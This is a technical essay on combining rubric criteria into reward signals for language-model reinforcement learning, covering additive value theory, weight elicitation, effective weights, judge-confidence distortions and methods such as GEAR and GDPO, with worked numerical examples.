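In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant compares offices by the commute and the percentage of clients who live nearby. The consultant says that an office with a 20-minute commute and 70 per cent of clients nearby is exactly as good as one with a 25-minute commute and 78 per cent. An office with a 20-minute commute and 78 per cent is exactly as good as one with a 25-minute commute and 88 per cent. The steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 88 are therefore equal in value, because each makes up for the same five extra minutes of commuting, although the first is 8 percentage points and the second is 10.

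Repeating the question produces a series of steps of equal value. The consultant can then use one of these steps to divide the commute into equally valuable steps too. The procedure determines how much the levels of each criterion differ in value and how much of one criterion makes up for a given change in the other. The consultant only has to say when two complete options are equally good.

Bouyssou and Pirlot reply to the objection that an additive model is arbitrary by saying that the values "will precisely be assessed so that additivity holds". A rubric developer works in the reverse order, first labeling the levels 1 to 5 and then adding the labels. If the developer chose those labels before anyone compared complete answers, Bouyssou and Pirlot's defense doesn't apply.

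### The conditions

The most important condition is preferential independence, which means that when two answers share the same level on some criteria, that shared level does not affect which answer is better. Suppose one medical answer scores 5 for completeness and 2 for clarity, and another scores 2 and 5. A clinician might prefer the more complete answer if both are fully accurate, but the less complete one if both contain dangerous errors, because it gives the patient less bad advice to follow. No choice of values for the score levels can make the sums match both preferences, because the two answers in each pair have the same accuracy value, which cancels out when their sums are compared.

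Independence must hold for every group of criteria, not only for each criterion separately. Bouyssou and Pirlot state the full result for three or more criteria, at least three of which make some difference to the person's preferences. It also assumes *restricted solvability*. If one level of a criterion would make an answer better than a rival and another would make it worse, some level must make the two equally good. Given these assumptions, an additive value function exists exactly when the judgements meet three conditions:

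| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two answers, and the comparisons never form a cycle. |
| Independence | Levels that two answers share never affect which is better. |
| Archimedean condition | Enough equal steps, however small, eventually exceed any difference on the same criterion. |

With only two criteria, the judgements must also meet a further consistency requirement, the Thomsen condition.

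The values are then fixed, except that the developer can multiply all of them by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each criterion. The developer can't, for example, stretch the accuracy scale alone. Neither of the permitted changes affects GRPO's advantages.

A rubric with five levels per criterion rarely satisfies solvability, because making two answers equally good may require a level between 3 and 4. For a finite set of answers, independence alone is no longer enough, so Bouyssou and Pirlot replace these conditions with an endless series of consistency requirements. In practice, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can check whether suitable values exist for a particular set of judgements.

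The values are also less certain in the finite case. One of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples can be applied to a rubric with three levels of accuracy and two of clarity. In that example, good accuracy is worth 3, poor accuracy 0, clear writing 3 and unclear writing 0.5.

| Answer, from best to worst | Total if fair accuracy is worth 1 | Total if fair accuracy is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good accuracy, clear | 6 | 6 |
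| Fair accuracy, clear | 4 | 5 |
| Good accuracy, unclear | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Poor accuracy, clear | 3 | 3 |
| Fair accuracy, unclear | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Poor accuracy, unclear | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns rank the six answers in the same order. With the other values unchanged, fair accuracy could be worth anything between 0.5 and 2.5 without changing that order. Even a complete ranking of the possible answers can therefore leave the size of the steps largely undetermined.

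### From a ranking to a reward

Even when totals reproduce a person's ranking of answers, the ranking doesn't justify the gaps between them. Taking the exponential of each total turns the sum into a product and gives the same ranking, but it changes the gaps. For three answers with totals of 0, 1 and 2, this moves the middle answer's GRPO advantage from 0 to −0.36. To choose between the total and its exponential as the reward, the developer needs judgements about how much better one answer is than another.

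Decision analysts call these judgements strengths of preference. They are controversial because no choice between two options reveals them directly. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, argue that common practice depends on them anyway. Analysts usually ask about each criterion separately and then add the results. This requires *difference independence*, meaning that a given improvement on one criterion is equally large whatever the levels of the others.

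Smith and Dyer illustrate what can go wrong using a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for spending. These preferences satisfy preferential independence, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally say 0.6, but the values add correctly only if the midpoint is about 0.45. The answer of 0.6 fails because higher quality is worth more in a longer life, which violates difference independence.

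Adding the natural answers can produce a wrong ranking. With spending held constant, this person is indifferent between one year at quality 0.4 and four years at quality 0.2, since 0.4 × √1 = 0.2 × √4. To match that indifference, a weighted sum of quality and the square root of years must give 0.2 of quality the same weight as the step from one year to four. The sum then ties one year at quality 0.6 with four years at quality 0.4. But the person prefers the four years, since 0.4 × √4 = 0.8 and 0.6 × √1 = 0.6.

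A developer who writes five accuracy levels without considering the other criteria makes the same assumption. Smith and Dyer advise checking it by asking whether an improvement on one criterion matters more when scores on the others are high.

### What a weight means

In an additive model, the weights determine how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) explains how to find them, using the example of someone buying a house. The buyer scores each criterion from 0 for the worst house on offer to 100 for the best. Prices run from £220,000 down to £120,000, and sizes from 500 to 700 square feet. The buyer then imagines a house that is worst on every criterion and decides which one they would most like to improve from worst to best, a change called a *swing*. In this example the buyer chooses the full reduction in price,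 which gets a weight of 1.

Another question gives the weight for size. Suppose the buyer is indifferent between a 500-square-foot house at £180,000 and a 700-square-foot house at £220,000. On the buyer's price scale, £180,000 scores 50 and £220,000 scores 0. The extra 200 square feet are worth 50 points of price, so the weight for size is 0.5.

A criterion's weight depends on its range. If the largest house had 900 square feet and each extra square foot were equally valuable, the swing in size would be worth 100 points and the weight on size would double, even though the buyer's tastes had not changed. Morton therefore rejects questions about how important a criterion is, as do Bouyssou and Pirlot. People can answer such questions, but their answers don't refer to any particular improvement.

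The same applies to accuracy in a rubric. Moving from the lowest level to "no errors" deserves a modest weight if the lowest level means "a few slips in background detail", but a very large one if it means "a dangerous dose". A clinician asked how important accuracy is would probably say "very" in both cases, so it is better to ask how much completeness the clinician would give up to turn the dangerous dose into a safe one.

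Developers often ask how important each criterion is. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes earlier work that asked a language model "How much more important is criterion A than criterion B?" Its own method avoids this vague question by giving more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between groups of known quality. But like discrimination in item response models, these weights don't show how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

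Vague questions about importance can still produce useful weights. The method in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare criteria in pairs by importance and revise inconsistent comparisons. These weights predicted preferences between answers up to 5.79 per cent better than equal weights. One likely reason is that a yes/no criterion describes a specific success or failure, so asking which of two is more important comes close to asking which would be worse to fail. The paper warns that a language model may not know enough to make these comparisons in fields such as healthcare.

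### Learning weights or level values from preferences

Developers can also estimate exchange rates between criteria from people's choices. In *Beyond Pixels*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate AI-generated pictures of home interiors from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They then collected 750 comparisons of overall appearance and fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each picture's utility was a weighted sum of its four scores. The relative weights were 1.000 for harmony, 0.380 for lighting, 0.353 for layout and 0.100 for distortion. The weighted sum predicted 56.7 per cent of outcomes (win, loss or tie). Harmony alone predicted 54.1 per cent, and equal weights did worse, at 50.3 per cent.

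People may mind distorted furniture more than the low weight for distortion suggests. The model's distortion ratings correlated at only 0.657 with those of professional designers, compared with 0.896 for harmony. A noisy score predicts preferences less well, so it tends to get a smaller weight even if people care about the quality it measures. Fitted weights therefore reflect both the exchange rate between qualities and the reliability of the scores, and they may need refitting when the judge improves.

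Gao and colleagues fitted the weights but kept the numbers 1 to 5. A weight rescales every step of a scale equally, so it can't change the steps' relative sizes. Suppose a clinician would accept a drop in clarity from 5 to 1 to raise accuracy from 2 to 3, but wouldn't accept a drop in clarity from 5 to 4 to raise accuracy from 4 to 5. No weights can fit both judgements, because a point of accuracy would have to be worth more than four points of clarity and also less than one. Separate values for each level can fit both by making the step from 2 to 3 in accuracy larger than the step from 4 to 5.

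Bouyssou and Pirlot describe UTA, a method that fits level values in this way. A person ranks some familiar options, and each comparison becomes an inequality between sums of unknown values. Linear programming then finds values that satisfy the inequalities or come close. Usually many sets of values fit equally well, so the analyst should compare several before relying on one. UTA needs more data than fitting weights because it estimates every step between levels. Three criteria with five levels each have twelve steps but only three weights. For yes/no criteria the two approaches are the same, since each criterion has only one step.

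The best weights also depend on the task. In *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce writing, sums with equal weights matched 82.5 per cent of people's held-out preferences. Fitting one set of weights for all tasks raised this to 85.2 per cent, fitting a set for each category raised it to 87.1 per cent, and fitting a set for each task raised it to 89.0 per cent. A developer therefore needs preference data for each task to get the full improvement.

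Other evidence suggests that weights often matter less than the criteria themselves. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts the same and varied only how they were combined. Changing the weighting raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with one judge and not at all with another. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a plain average of ten judges, each with its own rubric, explained about 50 per cent of the variation in preference scores. The best single judge explained 35 per cent, and learned combinations did better than the plain average.

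Fitted weights also reflect whose preferences the developer collected. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that longer answers tended to win in one preference dataset and lose in another. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviewers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, who gave each paper an overall score as well as scores for contribution, soundness and presentation. Using a simplified model of the review process, they estimated that nearly 16 per cent of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria the same way.

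Kitch and Shah also tested the additive form itself. Assuming only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating, they proved that for some worst-case patterns of preference, the best additive model can rank items about as badly as guessing, even if every level has its own value. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, their more flexible method reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69 per cent compared with a weighted sum, but the gain was small compared with the noise in the ratings. The case for a non-additive rule is therefore strongest when the developer can say in advance how the criteria interact.

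### When one criterion depends on another

For example, correct citation formatting helps the reader only if the source exists; with an invented source, it adds nothing and may make the invention more convincing. A higher formatting score should therefore raise the total only when the source exists, but a sum raises it by the same amount in both cases.

Criteria can also depend on each other because one can substitute for another. In one of Morton's examples, a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either one if the other is there. Morton suggests replacing both with one criterion, access to exercise. Similarly, a rubric could replace its two citation criteria with "cites a real source in the correct format", although an answer that cites a real source in the wrong format would then earn nothing. Grouping criteria that must all hold, as in *Scoring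 Higher, Answering Worse*, also gives no credit for meeting only some of them.

Another option is to keep the criteria separate but combine them by some method other than addition. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by its quality. Morton points out that adding the two would make no sense, because excellent health that lasts no time at all would still count as a benefit.

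### Correcting for false credit

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to rubric rewards. They use *false credit propagation* to mean that a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that makes it relevant is missing. This can happen even when every individual verdict is correct. For example, a citation to an invented source can earn points for correct formatting.

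Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of the rubric in which links run from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. A language model, Qwen3-8B, creates the links from the question and the rubric before seeing any answers. It labels each link as a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation, meaning that the dependent criterion applies only if the condition holds. Each type has a retention factor λ, the share of the criterion's score that remains if the condition certainly fails. If p_i is the judge's probability that an answer meets criterion i, the adjusted probability is

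q_i = p_i × product over its conditions j of (q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji)

The reward is the usual normalised weighted sum with q_i in place of p_i. The table shows the effect when the judge gives a condition a probability of only 0.1. The examples come from the instructions for labelling medical rubrics.

| Type of link | Example | λ | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | suggests a muscle strain → adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 | 0.64 |
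| Strong prerequisite | explains that the potassium level is normal → concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Activation | mentions that the patient is pregnant → recommends a drug unsafe in pregnancy (a fault) | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose "the source exists" has weight 5 and a probability of 0.1, and "the citation is correctly formatted" has weight 2 and a probability of 1. The ordinary reward is 2.5/7, or 0.36. If the first criterion is a strong prerequisite for the second, the formatting contributes 0.56 points instead of 2, and the reward falls to 0.15.

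Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen3-8B judged the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the final policies. They compared GEAR with the ordinary sum and with hard gating, which gives a criterion no credit when its condition fails. They also tried the ordinary sum with the conditions written into the criteria. The scores are averages over the three kinds of task.

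| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Rewritten criteria, ordinary sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Rewriting the criteria achieved slightly more than half of GEAR's gain, so the rubrics' wording caused much of the problem. Hard gating did worse than the ordinary sum, probably because one mistaken verdict can remove the credit for several other criteria. The choice of links also mattered, since rearranging them at random lowered the Qwen policy's score on the medical tasks from 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 it scored with the ordinary sum.

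The gains appeared with more than one evaluator. GEAR beat the ordinary sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points under each benchmark's own scoring procedure. In a blind comparison of 250 answer pairs, people preferred the GEAR policy's answer in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would consider them correct.

Lv and colleagues also measured false credit directly, as the average share of a rubric's positive weight that a criterion contributed despite a failed condition. GEAR reduced it from 0.0922 to 0.0032, or by 96.5 per cent. A criterion keeps at least 60 per cent of its score when one weak prerequisite fails and at least 20 per cent when one strong prerequisite fails, so most of the reduction must come from activation links or from several failures at once. GEAR also removed legitimate credit. When the judge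 considered both a criterion and its condition met, GEAR kept only 27 per cent of the criterion's score on average, and hard gating kept 19 per cent. On 300 cases that people had labelled, GEAR kept 65 per cent and hard gating kept 23 per cent.

The developers chose the retention factors rather than measuring anyone's preferences. Stronger suppression reduced false credit further, but at the strongest setting the Qwen policy's average score fell from 72.6 to 68.0. Human checkers judged 91.7 per cent of 180 links valid, but their check couldn't show how many links were missing from the graph. A valid-looking link can also have the wrong effect. In the pregnancy example, an answer that recommends the unsafe drug and never mentions the pregnancy would largely escape the penalty, even though the drug is just as dangerous to the patient.

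GEAR can only reduce a criterion's contribution when a condition fails, so it can't represent substitutes such as the park and the swimming pool, where success on one criterion makes the other less valuable.

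## Stated weights and actual influence

A developer who uses a weighted sum has to choose the weights, and a small change in them can change which answer wins. Of the three medical answers, A scores 5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 3 for clarity, B scores 3, 4 and 4, and C scores 2, 5 and 5. If accuracy has weight w and the other two criteria split the remaining 1 − w equally, the totals are 2.5 + 2.5w for A, 4 − w for B and 5 − 3w for C. C wins when w is below 5/11, or about 0.45, and A wins when w is above it.

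| Weight on accuracy | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 4.00 | C, B, A |
| 0.44 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 3.68 | C, A, B |
| 0.48 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | A, C, B |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 3.20 | A, B, C |

The order reverses completely between w = 3/7 and w = 1/2. Few clinicians could say whether accuracy deserves 44 or 48 per cent of the weight. Yet at 44 per cent, C's advantage is +1.34 and GRPO encourages it more than any other answer, while at 48 per cent its advantage is −0.43 and GRPO discourages it.

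No choice of weights puts B first. One third of A's scores plus two thirds of C's gives 3 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 4.33 for clarity. These are at least as high as B's scores on every criterion, so B's total can't exceed both A's and C's. A developer who prefers B because it has no serious weakness can't express that preference by adjusting the weights.

### Effective weights

The criterion that drives a ranking depends on the scores as well as the weights. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, study this problem in composite indices, such as university league tables, and describe a measure that Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968. The *effective weight* of criterion i is

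(covariance of w_i x_i with the total R) / (variance of R)

where x_i is the score on the criterion. The covariance is positive if answers that score well on the criterion tend to have high totals, and negative if they tend to have low ones. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1. For answers A, B and C, with equal stated weights, they are:

| Criterion | Scores of A, B and C | Stated weight | Effective weight |
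|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5, 3, 2 | 0.33 | −1.5 |
| Completeness | 2, 4, 5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Clarity | 3, 4, 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Accuracy and completeness add up to 7 in every answer, so ranking the answers by total gives the same order as ranking them by clarity.

Effective weights affect what the policy learns during training. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely, and an update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus a tenth of its advantage. Average completeness rises from 3.67 to 3.79 and average clarity from 4.00 to 4.08, but average accuracy falls from 3.33 to 3.21. This kind of update changes the average score on each criterion in proportion to that score's covariance with the reward. The average score therefore falls on any criterion with a negative effective weight, even though the rubric awards points for it. Real updates also affect answers outside the group,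 so this calculation is an approximation.

### Spread and overlap

Answers' scores vary more on some criteria than on others, and the criteria with the wider spread have more influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages three measures of staff performance: publications, teaching, and administration. If the measures are unrelated and publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an effective weight of 0.78 and the other two have 0.11 each. (The paper prints 0.016 for the smaller figure, using the squared correlation with the index, but that measure also comes to 0.11.)

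A yes/no criterion that a share p of the answers meet has variance p(1 − p). Suppose recommending a safe dose has weight 5 and showing the calculation has weight 3, and that 15 of 16 answers meet the first criterion and 8 meet the second. If the two criteria are unrelated, the safe dose contributes 25 × 0.059 = 1.46 to the variance of the total and the calculation contributes 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Their effective weights are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the calculation has more influence on the ranking despite its lower stated weight. If all 16 answers recommended a safe dose, that criterion's effective weight would be zero.

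Graded scores can also have too little spread. Yu and colleagues point out that a text with one mistake and a text with ten can both score above 0.9 on a measure of similarity to the correct text, so the criterion barely affects the ranking. They stretch each criterion's scores within each group of answers before adding them. A threshold limits the stretching so that the best answer can't get full credit when every answer in the group fails.

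Overlap between criteria also changes their influence. If the dean's three measures have equal variance but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the effective weights are 0.23 for publications and 0.39 for each of the others. In the bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, "shows the calculation" and "uses the patient's weight and blood values" each have a weight of 3. An answer that does one will usually do the other and so earn 6 points, more than the 5 for the correct dose.

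Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, derive adjusted weights that cancel these effects. They standardise the scores so that every criterion has the same variance, then multiply the stated weights by the inverse of the criteria's correlation matrix. Each criterion's correlation with the total is then proportional to its stated weight. In the dean's case, the adjusted weights are 1 for publications and 0.59 for each of the others.

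Adjusting the weights so that each criterion has its stated influence on the total can be harmful in a reward. Suppose accuracy correlates at 0.7 with both completeness and clarity, which correlate at 0.2 with each other. To give all three the same correlation with the total, accuracy needs a weight of −0.91 and the others need 1.36 each. Raising an answer's accuracy score alone would then lower its reward. Paruolo and colleagues found that in most of the six indices they examined, no set of non-negative weights could give the measures their stated importance.

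It isn't clear that a developer should want effective weights to match stated ones. If a weight sets how much one criterion counts relative to another, an answer with a dangerous dose should lose 5 points no matter how many other answers avoid the error, and the ordinary sum already does this. Overlap is a fault when two criteria reward the same thing, but merging them fixes this without making any weight negative.

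### The judge's confidence as a hidden weight

A weighted sum also assumes that meeting a criterion raises its score by the same amount whichever criterion it is. This is rarely true of the confidence scores that Fan and colleagues calculate from the judge's "Yes" and "No" probabilities. They define the *reward gain* of criterion k as

Δ_k = (average score of answers that meet it) − (average score of answers that don't)

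A criterion with stated weight w_k has an effective weight of w_k Δ_k in the expected reward. On PointRubric, a dataset with correct labels for every criterion, Mistral-7B's gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Yes/no verdicts also have a gain, which is the share of successes that the judge accepts minus the share of failures that it accepts. Zhu's judge of science answers, which wrongly accepted about a tenth of the missing elements, had a gain of about 0.9. If a judge can't tell whether answers meet a criterion, the gain is 0 and even a large stated weight has no systematic effect.

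Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two answers, i and j, into three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. It depends only on how many more criteria i meets than j. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the effect of the judge's scores differing from their averages. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 12 and 12, which average 18. Answer i meets the second and third criteria, and j meets only the first. Then B = 18/3 = 6, and G = (−6 − 6 − 12)/3 = −8. B + G = −2, so although i meets more criteria, j gets the higher reward unless E is greater than 2.

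With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer and 86.44 per cent when it favoured the worse one. Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that failures averaged 0 and successes averaged 1, and the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. With a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset, RubricHub-6, it fell from 36.99 to 21.95 per cent.

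Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain magnifies their noise. A judge that barely separates successes from failures on a criterion may be unreliable there, in which case the small gain usefully limits that criterion's influence. Unequal gains can therefore make the ranking more accurate even when they misrepresent the developer's priorities.

Fan and colleagues' own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead. It pools the judge's scores on all criteria for a group of answers, then splits them into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It raises any score below the lower median to that median and reduces any score above the upper median to that one, so one very confident verdict can't outweigh several others. The share of groups in exactly the right order rose to 77.22 per cent with Mistral-7B on PointRubric and to 42.12 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B on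 RubricHub-6. Most of the benefit came from capping high scores. Capping only those scores put 1,004 of 1,964 groups in the right order across all the tests, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

These ranking tests treat the number of criteria met as the true order, so they can't show whether that count is a good measure of quality. In a more independent test, Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks and had a separate model score the results on WritingBench, on a scale from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.32. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.83, and training on clipped scores raised it to 52.24, averaged over three runs.

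Another of their tests shows how far a judge's scores can distort stated weights. The true order was a weighted total, with 3 points for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones, so those weights were correct by definition. Using them in the reward instead of equal weights improved the ranking in four of ten combinations of judge and method, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. They helped with both judges when the scores were yes/no verdicts. A small network that learned weights from the judge's scores beat equal weights in nine of the ten combinations.

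### Different scores, identical training signals

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a large lead and a small one can produce the same training signal. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two yes/no rewards. The paper's method, also called GDPO, compares answers within the group separately for each reward to get an advantage, then adds the advantages.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
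|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

The figures 0.71 and 1.41 use the sample standard deviation. With the population standard deviation, which gives the ±1.22 for A and C, they would be 1 and 2. Finally, GDPO rescales the sums across all the questions in the batch, which preserves the difference between a lead on one reward and a lead on both.

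GDPO generally gave better results than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained to call software tools averaged 32.81 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.18 per cent with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.66 per cent with GDPO and 76.33 per cent with GRPO. Another small policy scored 29.4 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. A 7-billion-parameter policy did slightly better with GRPO on two of five mathematics benchmarks. In programming with three rewards, pass rates were almost the same, though GDPO produced fewer bugs.

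Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish a lead of 1 from a lead of 2. But when Liu and colleagues tried this with the small tool-calling policy, none of its answers had the correct format after training.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend GDPO to continuous rewards. They train image-captioning models with separate rewards for correctness, coverage and language. They prove that under GRPO, with the other answers in the group fixed, every set of scores with the same total gets the same advantage. This is an objection to GRPO only if the total leaves out something that matters, because if the sum measures quality correctly, two answers with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage.

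GDPO also changes how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. In the group below, two yes/no criteria have equal weights. The advantages are calculated with the population standard deviation and shown before any rescaling across the batch.

| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
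| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

GDPO ranks P above Q because Q fails a criterion that the other three answers meet, although the rubric doesn't mark that criterion as more important. In a group of 16, failing a criterion that all the others meet lowers an answer's advantage by 4.13, while failing one that half the group meets lowers it by 2. GDPO would therefore rank an answer that fails two criteria of the second kind above an answer that fails only one of the first. As with Yazdani and colleagues' reward, the penalty for a failure depends on how rare the failure is, not how much harm it does.

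GDPO also does not always distinguish answers with equal totals. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers each total 1, but two meet only the first criterion and one meets only the second. With equal weights, the advantages for the two criteria are exact opposites and cancel to zero, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages.

Even a large change in a stated weight may have little effect on what a policy learns. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, or word fragments. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to difficulty,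 since writing shorter answers is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. When a policy can satisfy one criterion without losing much reward on the others, even a small weight favors doing so.

### Does adding scores weaken the signal?

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, argue that a sum gives the policy less to learn from because totals vary less than the scores behind them. They sort HealthBench criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and treat the reward R as a weighted average of the class scores. The weights β_m add up to 1. Suppose every class score has variance σ², and every correlation ρ_ij between two classes is below some limit ρ, which is itself less than 1. Then

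variance of R = σ² × (sum of β_m² + sum over i ≠ j of β_i β_j ρ_ij)

Because the weights add up to 1, the products β_i β_j with i ≠ j add up to 1 minus the sum of β_m². Replacing every correlation with the limit ρ gives

variance of R < σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × sum of β_m²)

The right-hand side is below σ² whenever there is more than one class. With five equal weights and a limit of 0.3, R has less than 44 per cent of the variance of a single class. Using 16 answers to each question, Lan and colleagues measured an average variance of 0.10 for the total and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the classes. The theorem has to assume equal variances, because a total can vary more than a class on which all the answers score alike.

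The next step of training reverses the loss of variance. Lan and colleagues' formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages in a group have a variance of 1 however little the totals vary. Some versions of GRPO omit this division, but a developer using one of them could offset a uniform loss of variance by multiplying all the rewards by a constant.

Summing still dilutes the signal from each class. If M equally weighted classes all correlate at ρ, the total correlates with each class at √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). With five classes and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.66. An answer whose accuracy is one standard deviation above the group's average therefore has an expected advantage of 0.66 from the total, compared with 1 if accuracy were the only reward. Some dilution is unavoidable because the advantage also has to reflect the other four classes. Adding scores can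 also improve the signal, because unrelated errors by the judge partly cancel and totals tie less often than scores on one or two yes/no criteria.

Lan and colleagues' alternative trains on one class at a time. Over five runs for each of four model sizes, it raised the average HealthBench score by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance argument can't easily explain this gain, and the order of the classes seems to matter. Searching for a good order raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 0.712 to as much as 0.746, although each class still appeared three times in the 15 rounds.

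### When equal weights are good enough

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that precise weights often matter little. In problems such as predicting students' grades, adding up standardised predictors often worked almost as well as statistically fitted weights, and better than expert judgement. This requires choosing relevant predictors and knowing whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights also have an advantage when data are scarce, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

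The arithmetic shows when this should carry over to rubrics. If K criteria have equal variance and every pair correlates at ρ, the correlation between a weighted total and an equally weighted one is

(sum of w_i) × √(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / √(K × ((1 − ρ) × sum of w_i² + ρ × (sum of w_i)²))

The six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric have weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. If scores on the criteria are uncorrelated, the weighted total and an equally weighted total correlate at 0.96. That correlation rises to 0.99 if every pair of criteria correlates at 0.3, and falls to 0.84 if every pair correlates at −0.15. Equal weights are therefore a safer substitute when answers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others than when improving on one usually means doing worse on another.

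Dawes also had outcomes, such as grades, to compare with the predictions. Rubrics often have no such outcome, because their criteria are parts of what the developer wants. And two totals can be highly correlated even if they disagree about a rare, dangerous answer.

Tests on fixed sets of answers give some support to the view that weights matter little. In *From Structure to Validity*, reweighting the same verdicts barely improved one judge's agreement with preferences and lowered the other's by 1.00 point. Organising the criteria into a hierarchy lowered agreement for both judges, by 0.60 and 1.67 points. But the original sum already used importance weights from 1 to 5, so the comparison doesn't test equal weights. EcomWriteBench does test them, and weights fitted to each task did clearly better.

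Both tests used existing answers. During training, two totals that agree closely on the policy's early answers can disagree on its later ones, because the policy moves towards whatever answers score highly under its own reward.

### Comparing weights with a panel's judgement

A developer can also test weights by asking a panel which criteria are essential. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, did this with 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and programming tasks. Five panel members labelled each criterion as essential or not, and the study calculated Lawshe's content validity ratio, a measure from personnel psychology:

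(number of "essential" votes − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel, so the ratio runs from −1, when nobody considers the criterion essential, to +1, when everybody does. Aich and colleagues then compared the order of the ratios with the order of the stated weights. In 12 rubrics every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no order to compare. In the other 48, the average rank correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of those it was negative, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to have more weight.

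However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, such as an emergency medical director and an interventional cardiologist for a task on cardiac care. The result therefore shows that human experts' weights differ from one model's view of what is essential, and either could be wrong. With only five votes, the ratio has six possible values, so ties may also have affected the correlations. A criterion can also be essential without deserving a large weight, if meeting it adds little beyond a minimum standard.

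Checking the wording of the criteria is unlikely to reveal poor weights. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to the others, the average correlation in the 35 altered rubrics fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest setting. The study's 17 other quality measures mostly depend on the text of the criteria, and only one responded to the change, the only one that uses the weights.

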